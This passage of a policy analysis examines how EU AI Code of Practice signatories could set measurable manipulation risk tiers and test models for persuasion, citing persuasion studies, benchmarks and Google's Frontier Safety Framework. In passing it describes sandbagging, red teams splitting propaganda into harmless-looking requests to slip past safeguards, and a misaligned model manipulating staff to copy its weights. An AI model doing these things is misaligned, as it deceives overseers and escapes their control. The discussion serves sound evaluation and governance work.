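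The Code makes no exception for immature science. Recital 7 calls for precaution particularly where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment, as is the case with manipulation. A signatory could reasonably publish a rough tier and explain its weaknesses, but omitting the tier until researchers agree on a better one would breach the commitment.

Because a company must define a tier that its models have not yet reached, it cannot treat whatever its newest model can do as acceptable. It has to describe a more dangerous level before a model gets there, and add another tier when a model reaches the highest one. The Framework must also outline the mitigations each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. Tiers therefore have to be precise enough for the company to forecast when a model will reach them, which is difficult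 if nobody has measured the underlying ability consistently.

The Code doesn't define "measurable" or give a unit, a method or a number. At a minimum, a tier should be defined clearly enough that two competent teams testing the same model would usually agree on whether the model has reached it. A definition such as "the model is dangerously persuasive" would be too vague for that.

Companies also choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that defining the criteria in advance keeps this freedom in check, because a provider can't loosen its standards when it wants to release a particular model. This is only partly true, since a company can still revise its Framework between models if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version. If a company raised its manipulation tier shortly before a model reached it, there would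 at least be a record of the change.

When the company applies the criteria, it must include a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability (under-elicitation), and mitigations that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

### Why weapons and cyber tiers are easier to write

METR's template shows what usable tiers look like for other risks. A model reaches the weapons tier if its expert-level, interactive guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The tier is based on skill because most people who might want such a weapon don't know how to make one, and a model that supplies the knowledge removes that obstacle. METR leaves nuclear weapons out of the tier because the main obstacle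 there is getting the material, and a model can't help much with that.

A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An attack on a test system either works or doesn't, and difficulty is measured in hours, so a company that needs a higher tier can choose a longer task. METR's version of 18 November 2025 adds a second cyber tier at 40 hours and raises the tier for automated AI research from 8 hours to 40.

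Manipulation has no equivalent of the missing skill, since anyone can try to persuade other people and many succeed a little. It has no equivalent of the solved challenge either, because a persuasion campaign produces a small average shift across many people. Task length doesn't help much in setting a tier, since changing someone's mind in an hour isn't obviously harder than doing it in five minutes. If models do become more persuasive, they will probably do so gradually, and a company could justify many different thresholds.

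Manipulators also face many obstacles that have little to do with eloquence. They need voters' attention, accounts that platforms don't delete, and an election close enough to swing. A model may help them most by supplying cheap labour, and no test of a single conversation will detect that help.

METR's attempts to write a risk tier for manipulation illustrate the problem. An undated earlier version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third draft of the Code, did include one. A model would reach the tier by manipulating people at scale into taking "harmful actions they would not otherwise take", whether by exploiting cognitive vulnerabilities, creating persuasive false beliefs or running personalised campaigns. In a note, METR called this definition vague and suggested that companies make it more specific. It left the justification and the scenarios blank.

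METR removed that wording in the version of 13 August 2025, written after the final Code appeared. The template quotes the Code's entry, notes that companies should define a measurable tier, and continues with "Risk tier: …". The November version has the same ellipsis, although Google had published its own manipulation threshold on 22 September (Google DeepMind, 2025). No newer version of the template seems to have appeared since.

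| | Earlier version, on the third draft | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Attacks of nation-state sophistication | 8-hour challenges | 8-hour and 40-hour challenges |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Expert guidance for non-experts | Same, with comparison to named models | Same |
| Automated AI research | Roughly doubles the pace of progress | 8-hour projects, or doubles researchers' speed | 40-hour projects, or doubles researchers' speed |
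| Manipulation | Worded, but "vague" | Blank | Blank |

The evidence has limits. In June 2026, METR's *Published company policies* still described the template as "illustrative only" and not a recommendation, and a blank in a template doesn't prove that nobody could fill it. METR is best known for measuring how well models work autonomously, so it may have had less to contribute on persuasion. Still, it wrote and revised tiers for the other three named risks, and in all three versions the only tests it suggests for manipulation are the same two studies of persuasive text. I expect most companies without a dedicated persuasion team to have the same trouble writing tiers for manipulation.

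The November version does use persuasion in another tier, which covers models capable of sabotaging the company that built them. One sign is that the model has "extreme and/or superhuman capabilities" in a narrow field such as cybersecurity or persuasion. A company that copied the template would therefore have to respond to superhuman persuasion as a threat to its own safety work, but it would have no tier for what the same ability could do to voters. The manipulation entry lists mitigations, such as monitoring for large-scale political propaganda, but has no tier that determines when a company needs them.

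A company could borrow the cyber approach and define a tier by campaign work. A model might reach the tier if it succeeded in half of its simulated attempts at an influence operation that would take an experienced team a month. This would be measurable and would capture the labour a model saves. But it would mostly test planning and the management of fake accounts, and the company would still not know whether anyone believed the messages.

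### A worked example

The more obvious approach is to compare the model with a skilled person. All numbers in this example are invented for illustration and are not recommended thresholds or estimates for any real model.

Suppose a company measures how far a conversation with its model changes people's attitudes, and divides this by the change that professional human persuaders achieve under the same conditions. It sets tier 1 at a ratio of 1.0, tier 2 at 1.5 and tier 3 at 2.5. Under its Framework, a tier 2 model is unacceptable unless certain mitigations are in place, including checks on customers who want to send political messages in bulk.

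The company randomly assigns 12,000 volunteers to three equal groups. One group discusses a policy with the model, another discusses it with the professionals, and a control group talks about something unrelated. Everyone rates the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with the control group, the professionals move people by 6 points on average and the model moves them by 7.2:

7.2 ÷ 6 = 1.2

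If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.05 to 1.37. The whole interval is below 1.5, so the model appears not to have reached tier 2.

The company then adds a 15% safety margin because it suspects that a determined campaign would get more out of the model than its testers did. The margin raises the central estimate to 1.2 × 1.15 = 1.38, which is still below the tier, and the top of the interval to 1.37 × 1.15 = 1.58, which is above it.

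The Code doesn't specify which figure to use, and here the choice decides the outcome. The higher figure is easier to defend because Measure 4.1 requires the margin to take account of uncertainties in the assessment generally. Chance variation in the experiment and under-elicitation are separate sources of uncertainty, and a company that used the central estimate would allow only for under-elicitation. However, stacking cautious assumptions will sometimes restrict a harmless model, which gets expensive if the company does it for every risk.

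Suppose the company uses the higher figure and treats the model as tier 2. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, so it can't release the model as planned. It introduces the customer checks, trains the model to refuse certain requests, tests whether these measures work, and repeats the assessment. If the risk is then acceptable, it can release the model; otherwise, it has to restrict the release further or withhold the model. The model still hasn't reached tier 3, so the company doesn't need to write a new tier.

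Even a company that used the central estimate would need to consider Measure 4.2, which also applies when a signatory can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. A ratio of 1.38 is close enough to 1.5 that another round of training could raise it to that level. The measure covers continued development and the company's own use of the model as well as its release.

### When the risk changes and the tier doesn't

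The company also needs an estimate of the risk. In its election scenario, a campaign uses the model to talk to 200,000 voters. The company assumes that 2% of them decide to switch from the leading candidate to the rival, and that 25% of those who switch still hold to the decision on polling day:

200,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1,000 switched votes

Without the campaign, the leading candidate would win by 30,000 votes. Each switched vote reduces that lead by two, so more than 15,000 votes would have to switch to change the result. The severity in this scenario looks low.

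The next two rows each change one assumption, again with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Voters reached | Switches that last | Votes switched | Persuasion ratio, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 200,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| Wider reach | 10 million | 25% | 50,000 | 1.58 |
| More lasting effect | 200,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 1.58 |

With wider reach, the campaign easily overturns the election, but the tier is the same because the model is no more persuasive in any single conversation. Persistence matters less than reach here, because even if every switch lasted, the original campaign would change only 4,000 votes.

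Human persuaders could hardly run the larger campaign. At 20 minutes per conversation, 10 million conversations would take about 3.3 million hours, or roughly 2,000 people working full-time for a year. The model's most dangerous advantage over the professionals in this scenario is that it can hold all those conversations at once, and a ratio based on individual conversations does not capture this advantage.

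Under the Code, a tier may incorporate risk estimates as well as capabilities, so the company could apply tier 2 mitigations at a lower ratio once a model can run very large numbers of conversations cheaply. The company must also consider the whole risk analysis when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If the estimate showed that a campaign could plausibly overturn an election, the company couldn't justify the release just by showing that the model was below a tier.

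### Published proposals and objections to them

Few organisations have proposed a threshold for manipulation, and the published wording tends to be qualitative. Google's threshold covers models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Like METR's abandoned wording, it still requires someone to decide how much change is substantial.

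AI45Lab, a research group linked to Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests a range of frontier models on five risks, one of which is persuasion and manipulation, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*. Comparisons like this can show which model is more persuasive, and a company could use them to track progress towards a tier. They don't by themselves show how persuasive a model has to be before it is dangerous.

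Another option is to start from the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two kinds of threshold in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A capability threshold sets a level of ability, which the Forum calls "an indirect proxy for risk". An outcome-based threshold specifies an intolerable result and the scenarios that could lead to it, and the company tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

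Outcome-based thresholds are attractive for manipulation because persuasion is widely useful. The ability that helps a campaign mislead voters also helps a doctor persuade a patient to quit smoking, and a threshold based on ability alone treats the two alike. But under an outcome-based threshold, a company could nearly always argue that its model doesn't *uniquely* enable a scenario, because propaganda existed long before language models. On its own, such a threshold would also fail Measure 4.1, which requires a tier defined by capability. A signatory could combine the two approaches by stating a level of persuasiveness and explaining which outcome makes that level dangerous.

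Comparing the model with a human professional, as in the worked example, has the same problem with honest persuasion. A model could reach tier 2 by giving people accurate information unusually clearly. The company could restrict the test to false claims or deceptive techniques, but it would then need a reliable way to identify them. The company would also have to decide which professionals to use and how well to pay them, and the model would look more dangerous when compared with mediocre persuaders than with excellent ones.

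A single number also probably can't represent a model's ability to manipulate. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants on subjects such as finance and health. According to an automatically generated summary by Endigest, success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another. If that finding holds up, a company that tests political persuasion can't assume that its model is equally good or bad at talking people into a fraudulent investment. It would need a tier for each domain or a rule that the worst result sets the tier. The rule is simpler and more cautious, but testing more domains makes it more likely that one result crosses the threshold by chance.

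A test on the public would miss a model that manipulates the staff of the company that built it, for instance to get help copying its own weights, the files that would let someone run it elsewhere. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes that companies address this risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, before they deploy a model internally. The company would then have to explain why its staff are safe from manipulation, instead of waiting for a score to cross a threshold. Under the Code, a safety case could support the company's justification that the risk is acceptable, but it couldn't replace the tier.

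The broadest objection is that companies write the tiers by which the AI Office will judge them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that giving providers extensive discretion under the AI Act's codes and standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. The concern applies at least as strongly to manipulation. If a company set an absurdly lax tier for biological weapons, many biologists could say so. There is no comparable consensus on whether a persuasion ratio of 1.5 is too high, so a company could set a tier that its models are unlikely to reach for years and still give a respectable justification.

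## What counts as an adequate test of manipulation

A risk tier is useful only if the company can find out whether its model has reached it. Measure 3.2 of the Code requires companies to test for this, and Appendix 3 sets the standards for the tests. Both cover every systemic risk and neither mentions manipulation, so each company has to work out how to apply the standards to manipulation.

### What Measure 3.2 requires

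In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the measure commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company can't defend a weak test by saying its competitors use it too.

The evaluations have to cover the modalities relevant to the risk. If a model can speak, testers should include voice, because a call in a colleague's cloned voice may persuade a finance minister when an email wouldn't. The company must also let testers explore freely for behaviour nobody predicted, and it must design the tests around the outside evidence it has gathered. If platforms report that influence operations now rely on long private chats, the company should test those rather than single social media posts.

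Because of the words "and/or", a company could arguably comply by testing capability alone, which would not show whether a chatbot manipulates people unprompted. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring efficacy (whether manipulation changes what people believe or do) separately from propensity (whether the model uses manipulative techniques).

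The Code's example methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. It suits manipulation well, because the Code's definition refers to "significantly enhancing capabilities". A company could give one group of amateur campaigners the model and another group ordinary software, then compare how many people each group persuaded.

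During development, a company may use quick automated tests that don't meet the standards in Appendix 3, but the assessment it completes before release must meet them in full.

### Valid and repeatable results

Under Appendix 3, evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its results are accurate for the setting in which testers ran it. The glossary's examples include using large enough samples, controlling for confounding factors and keeping test questions out of the training data. A persuasion experiment also needs a control group, because people often rate a policy slightly differently the second time even if no one has argued with them.

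External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. This standard is the hardest to meet when testing for manipulation, because a paid participant reads the messages to the end, while a voter may delete the first one. The Code doesn't require a test to replicate real conditions perfectly. A company can document how its test differs from them and run it in several settings.

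A test is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Anyone can rerun a benchmark, but an experiment on opinions about immigration policy might come out differently a month later, even if the original was sound, because opinions change with the news. A company can partly make up for this by repeating the experiment itself. Under the glossary, securely releasing the data, code and methods to the AI Office also counts as evidence of reproducibility.

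### Testing the model that a manipulator would have

Testers have to match the misuse actors in the company's scenarios, so the work varies a great deal. A well-written prompt may be enough to match an amateur, but a state-backed operation could fine-tune the model on thousands of conversations that had changed someone's mind and connect it to voter records. The test also has to match how the company expects customers to use the model. If the product will have memory and web search, a test of the bare model will probably understate the risk.

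A model that refuses to write propaganda may do badly in a persuasion test even though it would be very good at persuading people. Testers therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. They also have to minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

The company then has to test its safeguards under attack, and the more it relies on them, the more thorough the tests must be. A manipulation campaign can consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Asking for a letter from a worried nurse about hospital waiting times is ordinary, but ten thousand such letters under invented names are a disinformation campaign. A tester therefore learns very little from seeing a model refuse an outright request for propaganda. A better test would give a red team a whole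 campaign to run, let it split the work into harmless-looking requests, and measure how much it finishes before the safeguards stop it.

The Model Report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited, so the company needs both results.

### Who runs the tests, and for how long

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code's indicative qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, and three years of work in a relevant field. For manipulation, the relevant fields include political science, psychology and professional campaigning, so a team made up only of machine learning engineers would not meet the requirement.

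The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. That is plenty of time to run a set of benchmarks, but a first experiment on thousands of people will often take longer because the team has to obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. The time must suit the method and its novelty, so a company couldn't justify a rushed experiment by citing the 20-day figure.

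External evaluators must also test the model. They must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. If a company searches early and still can't appoint anyone qualified, it may go ahead without external evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable and justify their absence in its Model Report. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

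This exemption could become routine for manipulation. Many leading experts on persuasion work in universities, which may lack the security that AI companies expect and may not be able to free up staff within weeks. The AI Office could reasonably ask a company that used the exemption which research groups it had approached and how long before release it had approached them.

### Relying on an older model

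Appendix 2 lets providers skip external evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Providers make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt for manipulation but not for cyber offence.

A reference model must either have completed the full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A model from early 2025 can therefore become the safety benchmark for manipulation even if no one has tested it for manipulation.

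The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could materialise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
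- No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

If the model qualifies, then for that risk the company doesn't need external evaluators and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release.

Suppose a company released model A in May 2025 and now wants to release model B. In its chat experiments, both models shift people's attitudes by 9 points on a 100-point scale. On a benchmark of general planning and computer use, A scores 40 and B scores 70. (These numbers are invented.) Model A could write a persuasive message, but a campaign using it needed staff to manage the accounts and choose whom to contact. Model B can do those jobs itself and change tactics after each reply.

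Model B is no more persuasive than Model A, but it fails the comparison because its general score is far higher and the increase matters to the risk. One person could now run a campaign that used to need an office full of staff, which also creates a materially different scenario. The company therefore has to carry out the full assessment, including external evaluation.

A smaller, cheaper model C with lower general scores than A might qualify. But the company would still have to consider whether C is so cheap that people could run it in far greater numbers.

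The general-capability part will usually decide the comparison, because few light-weight benchmarks measure manipulation ability. If a benchmark can't distinguish a persuasive model from an unpersuasive one, equal scores aren't evidence that two models are similarly able to manipulate.

### What public benchmarks measure

*Bench-2-CoP* examined how well the benchmarks that developers commonly report cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. The team reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), BBQ (social bias), and three tests of reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. It added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.

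Experts labelled 597 of the questions. The team compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the closest match, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concerned the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Yet the paper reports 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

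The 0.3% figure is a much better guide to coverage than the high figure, which comes from the way the team mapped risks to their sources. The team counted 104,640 questions on hallucination and 56,249 on discriminatory bias as coverage of harmful manipulation, plus smaller numbers on handling several media and on misalignment. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, but a wrong answer to a chemistry question is not evidence that a model can sway voters. Questions with several labels can also be counted more than once. Without hallucination and bias, coverage falls below 6%, and most of what remains is text that describes pictures.

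These benchmarks therefore provide almost no evidence of manipulation capability. They lack external validity because they don't test a model's effect on people, and their internal validity is doubtful because training data often contains public test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* covers only six benchmarks, though, and companies also run confidential tests.

Newer benchmarks address manipulation more directly. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models from nine developers. Their September 2026 results include eleven tests classified under manipulation.

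In one of these, PersuSafety, testers ask the model to persuade someone for an unethical purpose, and the model fails if it accepts. SocialHarmBench consists of requests for harmful social and political content. DarkBench tests for flattery, promotion of the developer's own products and attempts to keep the user talking. The other eight include tests of whether the model corrects a misattributed quotation, how it rates democratic and autocratic leaders, and whether it agrees with statements from a mid-century authoritarian personality scale.

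The table gives scores for six of the developers from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The scores are for the worst-case view, which counts only the model's worst answer to each item.

| Developer | All manipulation tests | PersuSafety | SocialHarmBench | DarkBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.8 | 84.9 | 91.7 | 46.3 |
| OpenAI | 55.4 | 79.2 | 95.4 | 38.3 |
| xAI | 41.4 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 18.1 |
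| Google | 37.4 | 37.9 | 70.4 | 16.3 |
| Meta | 31.3 | 32.9 | 56.3 | 28.1 |
| Mistral | 26.7 | 10.0 | 24.6 | 9.4 |

The scores are averages over whichever models the team tested. Google's scores come from Gemini 3.6 Flash and the open Gemma 4 31B, so they are poor evidence about the company's most capable model.

PersuSafety and SocialHarmBench measure what a model is willing to do, so a skilled persuader that refuses scores higher than a poor one that agrees. DarkBench is the best fit for unprompted manipulation, and every developer does badly on it. Some of the political tests are only loosely related to manipulation, and developers score similarly on the one about leaders, all between 40.5 and 47.9.

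The dashboard lets users bring in capability through a weighted formula:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on a general intelligence index, and *w* is the weight the user chooses. With a safety score of 80, a capability score of 50 and a weight of 0.25, the combined score is about 71. At a weight of zero, the combined score reflects only behaviour. The index measures general ability, so even at a high weight the combined score does not measure how persuasive the model is.

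To make memorised answers less useful, Emmerson and colleagues also tested reworded questions and realistic scenarios with documents and a conversation history. They asked a person to check whether a sample of these variants still tested the same harm. Across all four risks, 83% did. For manipulation, 67% did, and only half of the simple rewordings. The samples were small (eight pairs for each combination of risk and method), but a company would struggle to claim internal validity if a third of its test items might have changed meaning. The two language models that graded the answers agreed with people less on manipulation (kappa of 0.66 and 0.71) than two people agreed with each other (0.79).

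Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation is hard to rewrite without changing the test, and they don't present the scores as a measure of legal compliance. Their system is easy to reproduce because the code, data and results are public. It is weak on elicitation, since a determined manipulator would try many more prompts and might fine-tune the model. It would work well for the quick checks that the Code allows during development. It can't supply the risk-specific half of the comparison with a reference model, because that half requires a measure of capability.

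### Testing AI against expert persuaders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has worked with the University of Oxford to measure persuasion directly. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting data and published the results in June 2026 as a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

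In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Software assigned the partners at random, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. A control group discussed a non-political subject with ChatGPT-4o. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

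The AI partners were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information. Their human rivals ranged from crowd workers to professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

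| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The changes are relative to the control group. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no person's estimated effect was significantly larger than the AI's after the team accounted for chance.

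If a company defined its tier by how persuasive a model is relative to humans, it would calculate a ratio of about 1.6 from these results using the debaters as the baseline, 1.9 using the canvassers and 2.7 using crowd workers.

Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Testers who cap the length of a model's replies would therefore understate what it can do.

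The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost no more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. Both findings are worrying for the Code's category of deception. But the researchers didn't instruct the models to lie, so the experiment can't show how well a deliberately dishonest model would do.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

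Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. The follow-up didn't measure how fast the effect on attitudes faded, so a company couldn't tell how much of it would last through the two weeks before a vote.

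Hackenburg and colleagues provide strong evidence about capability and short-term effects but none about propensity, because they told the models to persuade. The experiments have high internal validity, with random assignment, a control group and checks that dropouts didn't explain the AI's lead.

External validity is more of a problem. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in text, and none of them had to make an official decision. The team also disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders. The experiments would meet the elicitation standard for an amateur with a good prompt, but probably not for a well-funded operation that could fine-tune a model on successful conversations. They were not designed to test safeguards, and because they compare AI with people, they don't measure how much AI helps a human persuader. A company would need other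 tests for both.

The results also make it harder to use older models as safe references. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on the market before July 2025 and were among the models that beat the experts. A company that used such a model as its reference for manipulation would have to explain why that result isn't a reasonable ground to doubt that the risk is acceptable.

Repeating the whole study before every release would be impractical because it took about seven months, but most of the difficulty lay in involving human experts. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so their pay for 1,000 AI conversations of 14 minutes would be roughly £2,800, counting only the chats. A large developer could easily afford to test each new model on people alongside an older one that it had already compared with experts. It would need a large sample, because two successive models might differ by less than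 one point, and even with about 1,000 conversations per human group, the AI's lead over the debaters could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.1 to 6.1 points.

A signatory's consent forms would also have to allow for disclosure, because the Code requires it to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation in its Model Report, and to provide more if the AI Office asks. The UK AI Security Institute released the data behind its results and 24 example conversations, but it withheld the other conversations because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

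### What testers can't do to people

An ethics committee at Oxford and a review board at the Institute approved the experiments, and every participant gave informed consent. Those protections rule out the most realistic test, because to find out whether a model could mislead ten million voters, a company would have to mislead them, causing the harm the test was meant to prevent.

Smaller experiments have the same difficulty. A researcher could tell 4,000 volunteers an invented story about a real candidate and correct it afterwards, but some might go on believing it or repeat it to friends before the correction. Consent also makes hidden influence hard to study, because people who have signed up for an experiment are already alert.

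Testers can get closer to real conditions by using invented candidates and companies, with small real payments that depend on participants' decisions. A ministry or central bank could agree to unannounced exercises that test high-stakes decision-makers, much as many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Officials would know that such exercises happen but not which calls were exercises, and no real policy would depend on the result. A few dozen officials would be too few for precise estimates, but they would give the company some evidence about people it can't otherwise study.

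## Google's manipulation threshold and its tests on people

Google has published a capability threshold for manipulation and has tested one of its models on more than 10,000 people. The threshold looks like the kind of tier the Code requires, because it describes a level that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached, by Google's assessment. It is much more doubtful that the threshold is measurable, since Google has attached no numbers to it.

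### How manipulation entered the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out procedures for handling severe risks from the company's most capable models. It centers on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The first version appeared in May 2024 and the second in February 2025. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, added a level for manipulation.

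Google announced its manipulation threshold about ten weeks after the Code came out. The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), doesn't mention the Code. It presents the threshold as a way of putting Google's own research on manipulation into practice, and the company's researchers had published a taxonomy of manipulative techniques in 2024. The Code and this research may both have contributed to the decision.

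Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 with the same wording for manipulation. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the only update without a press release, although Google did add a short note to the September announcement. In late July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed 3.1 as the latest version.

Google labels the level "exploratory" in both versions and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Even so, in version 3.0 Google judged whether manipulation risks were acceptable under the same rules as weapons and cyber-attack risks. It expressly declined to attach such rules to its misalignment levels, which it also called exploratory.

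### What the level covers, compared with the Code

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it is good enough at manipulation to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". The change has to happen while people interact with the model, and in "identified high stakes contexts". The change must also reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

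Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that a threat actor uses the model to cause harm. This covers a consultancy that targets voters or an impostor who deceives a finance minister, but not a chatbot that manipulates people without being asked or a company whose product flatters millions of users. The Code's final text gives only a weak basis for covering flattery, but Google's threshold excludes it altogether.

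Version 3.1 of Google's framework has a separate level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "decision sabotage" among the threats considered under that level. That would presumably include a model that misleads the staff who decide what to do with it.

Google's phrase "beliefs and behavior" is narrower than the Code's "behaviour or beliefs". If a campaign used a model to convince several million people that an election had been rigged, but none of them acted on that belief, the Code would cover the campaign and Google's level, read literally, would not.

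Google's phrase "identified high stakes contexts" is broader than the Code's wording in some ways and narrower in others. The Code's wording depends on who is targeted, while Google's depends on the kind of decision at stake, so it can cover private people choosing how to invest their savings. A model that persuaded tens of thousands of pensioners to invest in a fraudulent fund would fit Google's level quite naturally, but it would fit the Code less well because the drafters removed fraud from the final text.

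But a context counts only if somebody has identified it, and the Framework contains no list of contexts. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google concentrated on domains where its internal experts thought severe harm was "least remote". Manipulation in another area, such as romantic companionship, could fall outside the level until Google adds that area.

The requirement that the change happen over the course of interactions with the model also excludes some cases. A chatbot that argues with voters one at a time meets it, but a model that writes ten thousand letters to newspapers doesn't, because the readers never interact with the model. The Code covers both, because it applies to what a model enables, and it emphasises multi-turn conversations without requiring them.

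Google also requires expected harm at a severe scale, whereas under the Code it is enough that a capability "could" undermine democracy or rights. "Expected" normally means weighted by probability, so a small chance of an enormous harm can count. The Framework gives no figure for "severe".

"Additional" means additional to a world without generative AI, a baseline that the Code leaves out. This is the most cautious part of the definition because everything generative AI contributes to manipulation counts towards the threshold.

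When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the level, it may consider, among other factors, what other companies' public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

That is a fair point about one release, but it works badly as a rule for the industry, because two companies with equally manipulative models could each cite the other as a reason not to strengthen safeguards. Google seems aware of this, since it writes that some mitigations help society only if the whole field adopts them. The allowance is also only one factor, alongside the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release and the record of past misuse. Still, a signatory that relied heavily on it would be arguing to the AI Office that a risk is acceptable because another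 company has already created it.

### What happens as a model approaches the level

Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, using what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, so that a model doesn't pass the level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. For manipulation, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The model reaches the alert threshold, and Google analyses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed.
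2. Google draws up a response plan. This usually means more safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, Google may simply adjust the alert threshold.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case.
4. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the model goes to outside users.

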